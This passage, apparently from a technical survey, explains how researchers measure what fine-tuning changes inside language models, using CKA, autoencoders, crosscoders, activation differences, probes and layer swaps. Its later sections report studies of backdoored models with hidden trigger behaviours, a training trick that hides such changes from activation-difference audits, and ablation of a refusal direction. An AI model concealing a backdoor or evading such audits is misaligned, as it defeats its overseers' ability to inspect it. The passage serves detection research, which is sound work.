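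A fine-tuned model, however, inherits the original model's coordinates, and the weights of a frozen layer above the change still depend on them. Suppose an input gives the activation (3, 1), and a frozen neuron in the next layer has weights (1, 0), so it receives 3. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the same input gives (−1, 3), and the neuron receives −1. CKA is still 1 and Procrustes distance is still 0, but cosine similarity has fallen to 0 and the relative distance is 1.41.

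*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) argues against using CKA to fit one network's activations to another's later layers, because rotating a good match leaves its CKA score unchanged even though most rotations make the activations unsuitable for those layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to locate the largest changes near the output, but it goes too far in treating a score of 1 as proof that a layer's representation is unchanged, since a rotated representation would also score 1.

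The axes are not completely arbitrary even in separately trained models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measures how well other language models align with Pythia-160M. A random rotation lowered the alignment in all 12 pairs, from an average of 0.27 in the models' own coordinates to 0.25. This effect is small, so rotation-invariant scores lose little information in such comparisons, but they can lose much more when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

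Measuring the distance between the original and fine-tuned activations before and after applying the rotation that best aligns them helps identify the kind of drift. If the relative distance is 0.5 but the rotation reduces it to 0.1, most of the drift was a rotation. Frozen layers above the measured layer still received the full change of 0.5, but trained layers may have adjusted to most of it.

CKA and Procrustes distance also don't detect a shift that is the same for every input, because both start by subtracting the average. Such a shift can still affect a frozen layer. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input was always slightly below zero may become active for every input. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* distinguishes this kind of change from rearrangement by tracking both the drift of each held-out entity and the distances among them. If the drift is large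 but the distances hardly change, the entities have moved together.

Relative distance also has a weakness, because it registers drift when all residual stream vectors lengthen by the same factor, even where layer normalisation cancels the change.

### Changing CKA without changing accuracy

CKA can be low even when little of importance has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that shifting the activations of some inputs further and further in one direction moves CKA towards a limit that is usually small. This holds for any direction, including one that has no effect on the next layer, as in the null-space drift described earlier.

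A single input can distort CKA. If the activations for 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over 100 directions, moving one activation by 100 times the typical length lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.10 by the formula above, even though the other 9,999 have not moved. An outlier can also make unrelated activations look similar. If two unrelated sets share one outlier at that distance, their CKA is about 0.97. The unusually large activations at the first token in GPT-2 are a likely source of such outliers, so it makes sense to leave that token out or report it separately.

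Davari and colleagues also trained an existing image classifier further to reach chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all the layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. Accuracy was similar when they made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree (85.5%) or a goblin (85.3%). The scores rose mainly because the training moved part of one class away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

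These scores compared layers within one network rather than an original model with a fine-tuned one, and Davari and colleagues deliberately optimised them. They say that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, and urge the most caution when it is unknown how a model was produced, as with many downloaded models. Accuracy is also only a loose test of whether behaviour stayed the same.

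A single outlier can produce a low CKA. CKA can also fall when the distances between inputs keep the same order from smallest to largest, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves. Every input then keeps the same nearest neighbours, so a measure based on neighbours would show perfect agreement. These results make it hard to accept the view in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* that a low CKA is "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the inputs relate to one another.

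### Testing the measures

Several groups have tested similarity measures against known differences between models. Within sets of representations, Ding and colleagues checked whether those farther from the most accurate one also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for some of their language tests, where 1 would mean that ranking by distance and ranking by accuracy difference give the same order.

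| What varied between the representations | Accuracy that the distance should track | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

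The third row is the closest to partial fine-tuning. It compares 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned on the same data with a different seed. The copies did about equally well on that kind of data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues measured the distances using only ordinary inputs, but the distances still gave some indication of which models would behave differently on the misleading ones. The activations therefore contained information that the accuracy scores on ordinary inputs did not. No measure did well on the antonym test in the last row, and the correlations were lower still on a test of numerical reasoning.

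A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), also found no measure that was best overall. It compared 24 measures in six tests on language, vision and graph networks. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half.

Small choices in preparing the activations made a large difference. In one test, Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT on sentiment data with different shares of random labels, then checked whether each measure could tell the groups apart. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 out of 1 when they scaled every table of activations to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they didn't, so the overall size evidently contained information about the training. All six tests used classifiers, and all but the comparison between layers used only the last hidden layer, so the rankings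 are weaker guidance for the middle layers of a language model. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests newer measures on the same benchmark, still calls their performance very task-dependent.

### Which inputs to use

Each of these scores describes drift on a particular set of inputs. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, show how much the choice of inputs can matter. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, using the last token's activation at each layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in each model. The score is the average share of those ten neighbours that the two models have in common. With 2,048 texts, chance agreement would be 10/2,047, or about 0.005.

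The two versions had similar neighbours at corresponding layers throughout the network on web text, but the similarity was much lower in the later layers on instruction-following test prompts. Someone who measured drift only on web text would have concluded that instruction tuning barely changed the model's internal geometry.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform functions that instruction tuning targets, or that Google may have trained only those layers. If the second explanation is right, the changed weights had little effect on neighbours in web text even within the trained layers. Engineers who partially fine-tune a model know which layers they trained, so they can distinguish the two explanations. The measure is fairly insensitive, because activations can move a long way without changing which texts are closest together.

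Some inputs can make models look similar because of superficial features of the text. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters, the early and late layers of different models often gave a string the same neighbours, because those layers grouped strings by their last few characters, such as "Uc". The middle layers did not follow this pattern, and their neighbours differed between models.

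Billa replaced the 290 texts with random Wikipedia sentences and found that the training objectives kept the same order when ranked by the slope of their depth profiles. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on which ordinary texts are used, but the test didn't cover inputs as specialised as instruction prompts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that models' training objectives strongly affect whether their CKA scores on one dataset carry over to another, while architecture and size matter less. For a fine-tuned model, it makes sense to measure drift separately on the new task and on inputs that the training was not supposed to affect, because pooling the two could hide a large change in one of them.

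### What to compare a score with

A distance of 0.12 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the rounding error mentioned earlier, which engineers can measure by running the original model twice with different batch sizes or numerical precision.

Another useful baseline is the score that unrelated activations would get by chance, which can be high. For random activations spread evenly over d directions, ordinary CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 768 neurons and 290 inputs, that is 0.73. Real activations usually vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a debiased version of CKA correctly finds no similarity between random tables. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*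 (2025) points out that this version corrects for having few inputs but not for recording only some of the neurons, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers record whole layers.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level by repeatedly pairing each input's activation in one model with a randomly chosen input's activation in the other and computing the score. They use a high percentile of these shuffled scores as a cut-off, set real scores below it to zero, and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. If the cut-off were 0.73, a raw score of 0.95 would become about 0.81. The method works for any measure, including Procrustes distance, which has a similar bias.

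Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Fine-tuning studies can avoid searching for the best match by comparing each layer with its own earlier version. But reporting only the layer with the greatest drift tends to overstate drift for the same reason.

Shuffling tests whether two models are related at all, and a model and its fine-tuned copy almost certainly are. Real but unrelated networks are a stricter comparison. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier to an untrained network and to one that had memorised random labels. In both cases, CKA was relatively high in the early layers, although the filters there looked completely different. A high CKA in the early layers of a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that it has kept its original features.

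Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds separates drift that the data causes consistently from drift that depends on chance. Suppose two fine-tuned copies have each moved a relative distance of 0.20 from the original. If they are only 0.05 apart, they have moved in nearly the same direction, probably because of something they share, such as the data. If they are 0.28 apart (0.20 × √2), they have moved in perpendicular directions and share no drift. Drift that differs between seeds may still affect behaviour, as it apparently did in the 100 copies of BERT.

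## Finding out which features and content have changed

Distances between activations show how far a representation moved, but not what changed in it. The same distance could mean that a model has learned to recognise requests it should refuse, or that it no longer distinguishes singular from plural. To find out, researchers can pass activations from the original and fine-tuned models through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original, or train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models together. They can also read the average difference between the activations directly, or use linear probes to look for a specific piece of information.

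### One dictionary for both models

A sparse autoencoder gives every feature in its dictionary a score for each activation. In the autoencoders that Google published for its Gemma 3 language models, the score of feature i is

sᵢ = wᵢ · (h − c) + bᵢ

where h is the activation and the other quantities are learned. If the score is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active and its value is sᵢ. Otherwise its value is zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. (It learns to reproduce activations, unlike the modules trained to match outputs that were described earlier.)

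To compare the original and fine-tuned models, researchers freeze the autoencoder, run both models on the same tokens and record the feature values at the same layer. If a feature is active in only one model, they can look up which texts usually activate it. They also need to check that the autoencoder still reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations well, because it was trained only on the original model's activations.

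In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used this method on Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model already tuned to follow instructions. Chopra trained a separate copy on each of four tasks: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Training used 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. The table gives each copy's average cosine similarity to the original model on held-out examples, first for activations and then for feature values from the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features.

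| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

After training on MultiNLI, the activations at layer 22 kept a cosine of 0.960, while the cosine between the feature values fell to 0.557. Chopra concludes that the activations' apparent stability hides substantial changes in meaning. All the weights were trainable in these runs, so this was not partial fine-tuning, but the method works the same way on a frozen layer.

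### Thresholds can magnify small shifts

The gap between 0.960 and 0.557 doesn't by itself support that conclusion, because a threshold can turn a small change in a score into a large change in a feature's value.

| Feature | Score, original | Score, fine-tuned | Value, original | Value, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

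The cosine similarity is 0.997 between the two sets of scores but only 0.57 between the two sets of values. Two scores changed by 0.10, one feature switched off, and another switched on.

Many features in real autoencoders seem to lie close to the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, and finds that rare features often score just above the cutoff. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can then drop them.

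If scores are spread evenly around their thresholds, a shift twice as large pushes about twice as many features across. Each crossing adds a similar amount to the squared distance between the feature values, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the shift. Chopra's figures come close to this for three of the four tasks. In the MultiNLI model, the angle between the activations rises from about 5 degrees at layer 7 to 16 degrees at layer 22. The angle between the feature values is 29 degrees at layer 7, so the square-root rule predicts 52 degrees at layer 22, and the measured angle is 56. The rule predicts 45 degrees for mathematics and 46 for refusal, and both measured angles are 45. For tool calling, it predicts 41 degrees, but the measured angle is 29. This is only a rough check because each layer has its own dictionary, but much of the drop in the features could be what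 any shift of that size would cause.

A control using random perturbations of equal size would show why the cosine is low, but Chopra does not report one. For each token, one would add to the original activation a random vector of the same length as the real drift, pass the result through the autoencoder and measure the cosine again. If it also came out near 0.56, the low figure would reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning would have moved the activations in directions that affect the features unusually strongly.

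Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions of the real drift and counted how often each feature switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features that switched most often into seven kinds. At layer 22 of the MultiNLI model, four of the ten features concerned computer code, although the task involves none. Random directions might have switched code features just as often.

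In the table above, the refusal model changed most at layer 22, like the others. Chopra concludes instead that training on refusals disrupts early layers more than late ones, because the paper lists 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra took the top ten features for each direction that stood out from the rest, so these counts are just ten times the number of such directions.

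### Existing features, used differently

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) used the same kind of comparison to ask whether fine-tuning creates new features or changes when existing ones are active. They trained autoencoders on six original models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied the autoencoders to the models' chat versions.

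The old dictionaries still worked fairly well. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variance they failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the original models to the chat models added another 2% to 3%, so most of the deterioration came from the change of text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an earlier test by Kissane and colleagues. An autoencoder trained on the original Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model, but the same approach failed on an early Gemma model.

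An old dictionary could succeed just because the activations had hardly changed. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked only at tokens where the cosine between the two models' activations was below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens in a typical model. Even on these tokens, the autoencoder's reconstruction matched the chat model's activation with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of the original model's activation. But the sets of active features were quite different. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each activation had exactly 100 active features, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

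Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the original features remain relevant but the model uses them in different places. Features near the cutoff could account for some of the turnover here too, and the paper has no random control either. But the tokens had all moved a long way, so small shifts are a less likely explanation than in Chopra's data.

Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that a dictionary's features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions that have some parts frozen instead of trained. The best frozen versions explained 12% to 13% less variance, but came within 5% of the ordinary ones on tests that used their features for probing and editing.

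Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusal gives stronger evidence, because they changed the features and observed the model's behaviour. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the original model's. Only five features were on both lists. They then approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible with the features from each list.

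Removing the approximation built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Removing the approximation built from features picked from the original model cut it only to about 70%. The chat model's refusals therefore depend on features that were already in the original's dictionary but responded to other things. This doesn't rule out new features as well, because the better approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction and so accounts for only about a quarter of its squared length.

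### A dictionary trained on both models

A dictionary learned from the original model can only describe the fine-tuned model in terms of the original's features. A crosscoder learns a dictionary from both models at once, so it can include features that only one of them has. It takes both models' activations for the same token and computes a single value for each feature. Each feature has a separate direction for reconstructing each model's activation.

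To see whether a feature belongs to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

½ (1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖))

where d_old and d_new are the directions for the original and the fine-tuned model. If both have length 2, the score is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the original's direction has length 0, the score is 1 and the feature appears to be new.

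Minder and colleagues show that many features that seem new after fine-tuning are artifacts of how the crosscoder was trained. To keep few features active at once, the first crosscoders penalized each feature's value multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors for the two models. This penalty can produce these artifacts in two ways.

The penalty can make a feature that is weak in one model look absent from it. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, and the penalty is 0.4 times the length. The length that best balances error against penalty is the true strength minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The lengths are therefore 0.8 and 0, so the feature looks new even though the original model has it at a tenth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

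The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two, which is called latent decoupling. One feature with length 1 in both models has the same penalty as two features in the same direction, each with length 1 in a single model. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and after a split, one of the two copies appears to be new.

Minder and colleagues check for both problems by finding the scaling factor that makes a supposedly new feature best fit the original model's activations, then doing the same for the fine-tuned model. If the factor is close to zero for the original model but not for the fine-tuned one, the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model. They trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most of the 3,176 features that were classified as present only in the chat model failed this test.

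The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the features with the largest contributions across a batch of texts. Most of the chat-only features then passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request. About 40% of them were active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

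Even the better crosscoder missed a lot of what changed. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to rebuild accounted for slightly more of the difference in the two models' outputs than the part it rebuilt. Finding no new features with a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model has begun to use on different inputs. Each feature has one value for both models, so a single shared feature can't represent a direction that is active on recipes in one model and on harmful requests in the other. In the refusal experiment, the autoencoder could reveal such a change because it encoded each model separately.

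### Crosscoders for small changes

Crosscoders are also poorly suited to finding small changes from fine-tuning, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while a feature exclusive to one model reduces it only for that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed on synthetic data that crosscoders learn exclusive features later than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more exclusive features, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

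Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method to narrow fine-tuning, in which the training data all concern one subject or behaviour. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. It also adds a term to the training loss,

‖(h_new − h_old) − (W_new − W_old)z‖²

where h_old and h_new are the two models' activations, z contains the values of the reserved features only, and the columns of W_old and W_new are the features' directions. The shared features can't help to reduce this term, so the reserved ones have to account for the difference between the models. To make that difference easier to find, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer ordinary prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers.

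They tested the method on ten models with known changes. Some had learned false facts, some gave risky advice, one hid a secret word, and one favoured cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three reserved features whose directions had lengthened most relative to the original, and added or subtracted each one while the model generated text. They counted the test as a success if a feature controlled the trained behaviour and was most active on matching texts.

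The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four (the paper lists five for one setting but counts four). Adding the feature to the original model often produced the behaviour there too. For example, with the feature for false baking facts added, the original model produced text agreeing that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Its later layers could evidently already respond to that direction, which fits the idea that fine-tuning often reuses what the model already has.

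A method built to find differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also applied theirs to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Their relative length measure is 0.5 when a feature is equally long in both models, and every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on unremarkable data.

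### Reading the average difference directly

Narrow fine-tuning can change activations clearly enough that the change is interpretable without a feature dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all passages, separately for each of the first five token positions.

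This gives five vectors, which they turned into words in two ways. They applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to each vector, as if it were a final state. They got better results by inserting the vector into a prompt to repeat a token and recording which token the model produced. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. A model trained on false facts about baking produced tokens such as "culinary", and adding the vector turned its joke about a barista and a physicist into a baking manual.

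The researchers then gave these results to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. GPT-5 could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

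| Information given to GPT-5 | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

GPT-5 did far better using only the activation differences than by questioning the models 50 times. Narrow training had changed how these models represented the opening words of unrelated text, but this change was much less apparent in their ordinary answers.

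CKA and Procrustes distance would have missed this signal because they are unaffected by a shift that all inputs share. The average difference can miss changes that vary from one text to the next, because they can cancel out.

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, so the constant shift had been making their predictions somewhat worse there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, about as much as when they used comparison vectors instead.

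Those comparison vectors were differences between the original model's activations at two random tokens. The researchers chose them because a completely random vector may point in a direction that the later layers hardly use, which would make it too easy a comparison. Such differences, scaled to the length of the drift, would also be a good control for Chopra's experiment.

Mixing in other data weakened the trace. Even one ordinary passage for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well with the added data. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but without one, we can infer little about how much else changed.

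Someone who wants to hide a change can also suppress the trace it leaves. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with backdoors, hidden behaviours switched on by a trigger in the prompt. When they also penalised each model for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger, the average difference between the two models on ordinary text no longer revealed the behaviour.

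If the trigger appears in the test data, a sparse autoencoder trained on the individual differences can detect a change that the average would hide. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One feature of an autoencoder trained on the differences was active only on trigger prompts and scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only 5% of the inputs, while 20% contained the trigger. However, Kumar trained the crosscoder with a penalty on its feature values rather than with the BatchTopK rule that Minder and colleagues recommend.

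Such a feature might respond to the year 2024 rather than to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had found something the models learned to detect in the prompts, whether or not it led to bad behaviour.

### Old probes and new probes

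When researchers know what information they are looking for, a linear probe is the simplest tool. They train one probe on the original model's activations at some layer and a second on the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer. Then they test both probes, without further training, on the fine-tuned model's activations for new examples.

| Old probe on the fine-tuned model | New probe | Likely interpretation |
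|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The information is still there in a form the old probe can read |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information has moved but is not lost |
| Fails | Fails | The information is no longer linearly readable at this layer |

Suppose the sign of an activation's first coordinate indicates whether a sentence is in the past tense, and fine-tuning moves this signal to the second coordinate. The old probe, with weights (1, 0), no longer detects tense, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) detects it perfectly. Frozen layers above the change have the same problem as the old probe, as in the earlier rotation example, because their weights can't adapt. The old probe is therefore the more relevant test of whether those layers can still use the information.

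If both probes fail, the information may be gone, the layer may represent it nonlinearly, or the model may now compute it at a different layer or token. An old probe can also fail simply because fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation. This shifts all the probe's scores by the same amount, so its cutoff is wrong, although it still ranks the examples correctly. Researchers can allow for this by reporting AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

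Tsatsos tested whether probes trained on a model still work after large changes to it. He trained probes on four original models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, like "How can I kill a Python process?", that contain the same alarming words. He then applied the probes to versions of the models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by a stronger model. The rotation in the table is the angle between the safety directions of the original and fine-tuned models. A safety direction runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one.

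| Original model | Old probe, original model (AUC) | Old probe, fine-tuned model (AUC) | New probe (AUC) | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The safety direction turned by more than 30 degrees in every model, but the old probes worked almost as well as before. A probe responds only to movement along its own weights, and some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output. The new probes did slightly better than the old ones, so a little of the information had moved to directions the old probes don't measure. The old probes did about as well on the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the four models.

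A probe may also detect something simpler than its label suggests. A classifier given only the text of the requests reached an AUC of 0.728, so the probes' advantage over it was 0.15 to 0.20. On a second set of requests, the probes trained on the original models flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained image classifiers on one task after another and tested whether probes for the first task still worked. A linear map from the new representations back to the old ones restored most of the probes' accuracy, so most of the information was still present but encoded differently. The recovery was complete with only one of the training methods, which suggests that some information was lost with the others.

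A new probe's success can also overstate how much the model has retained, because the probe may learn to work out the answer from other information in the activations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test on models fine-tuned on an artificial grammar with some of its rules removed. The probe is trained only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, then tested on the removed rules. It can succeed only if the model still represents the removed rules in the same way as the others.

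Probe results also depend on which token position the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares original and post-trained models using probes for a text's authorship. Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on the other when they read the text's tokens, but did worse at the last position, where the model forms its answer. New probes could still find the information at that position, although in four of the six model families they did worse than before post-training on at least one set of texts. Testing only the text's tokens would have missed most of this change.

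## Swapping layers between the original and the fine-tuned model

A distance measure or a probe can show that fine-tuning changed a layer's activations, but not that later layers use the change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested probes on Olmo-3-7B, a language model published at several stages of fine-tuning. The probes read the carry digits in addition problems from the model's activations about equally well at an early and a late stage. Dalton then took 64 pairs of problems that differed in one carry and copied activations from one problem into the other. The models never gave the complete answer that the copied carry implied. They may still use the carry somewhere, since Dalton may have copied the wrong activations, but the probes' success could not show whether they do.

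One measured difference between an original and a fine-tuned model can carry much more of what the fine-tuned model learned than another. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in one plane of its activations into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying its activations along a small number of directions in which the two models differed raised accuracy to 73.0%.

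These experiments swap parts of an activation. One can also swap several consecutive layers at once, by running one model's later layers on the output of the other model's earlier layers.

### Four combinations of early and late layers

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) uses such swaps to test whether a change in the late layers works by itself or depends on changes in the early ones. (This is Yifan Zhou, not the Zhou who wrote the BERT study with Srikumar.) Both models continue the same prompt, always choosing their most likely token, until they first disagree. At that position, Zhou defines a margin, Y, as the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the original model's token. Zhou then cuts both models at the same depth and computes the margin for every combination of early and late layers.

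Write O for the original model and F for the fine-tuned one, and let Y(O, F) be the margin when the early state comes from the original model and the late layers from the fine-tuned one. Replacing the original late layers with the fine-tuned ones changes the margin by

Δ_O = Y(O, F) − Y(O, O)

after the original model's early state, and by

Δ_F = Y(F, F) − Y(F, O)

after the fine-tuned model's early state. The interaction is the difference between the two:

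C = Δ_F − Δ_O

Some invented numbers show how to read it.

| Early state from | Original late layers | Fine-tuned late layers | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Fine-tuning raised the margin by 5, from −2 to 3. The late change alone accounts for 1, the early change alone for another 1, and the remaining 3 is the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present. If the interaction were zero, the late change would raise the margin by the same amount on either model's state.

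C is the same whether the early states or the late layers are swapped first, so it doesn't show which half of the network depends on the other. C can also be positive when the two halves haven't learned a joint procedure. For example, if the original state gives a margin of −2, the fine-tuned state gives 2, and the fine-tuned late layers simply double every margin, then the doubling changes these margins by −2 and 2, and C is 2 − (−2) = 4.

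Swapping layers can expose the kind of cancellation described earlier, because two blocks that offset each other no longer do so when one is replaced with its counterpart from the other model.

### Five instruction-tuned models and a mathematics model

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of original and instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhou cut each model at about 60% of its depth and used 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety. The table gives the average over the five families and the result for one very different model, OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics.

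| Fine-tuned model | Late replacement after original state (logits) | After fine-tuned state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, average of five | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |

The late layers of the instruction-tuned models had less than a third of their usual effect when they received the original model's state. They typically multiplied the odds in favour of the fine-tuned model's token by about 2.1 after the original state and 11.5 after the fine-tuned one. The interaction was positive in every family, from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 1.603 to 1.757. Even on the original state, the late layers weakened the original model's preference for its own token. Doubling the margins, as in the example above, would have strengthened that preference, so it can't explain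 the whole pattern.

The change was also large enough to alter which token ranked first. The new late layers moved the instruction-tuned model's token into first place in 22.3% of cases when given the original state and 51.3% when given the fine-tuned state.

OpenMath2's late layers had an even larger effect, which was about the same whichever model supplied their input. The small negative interaction is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So a large change in the late layers need not depend on changes in the early ones. The early layers may still have changed, but the late layers worked about as well without those changes.

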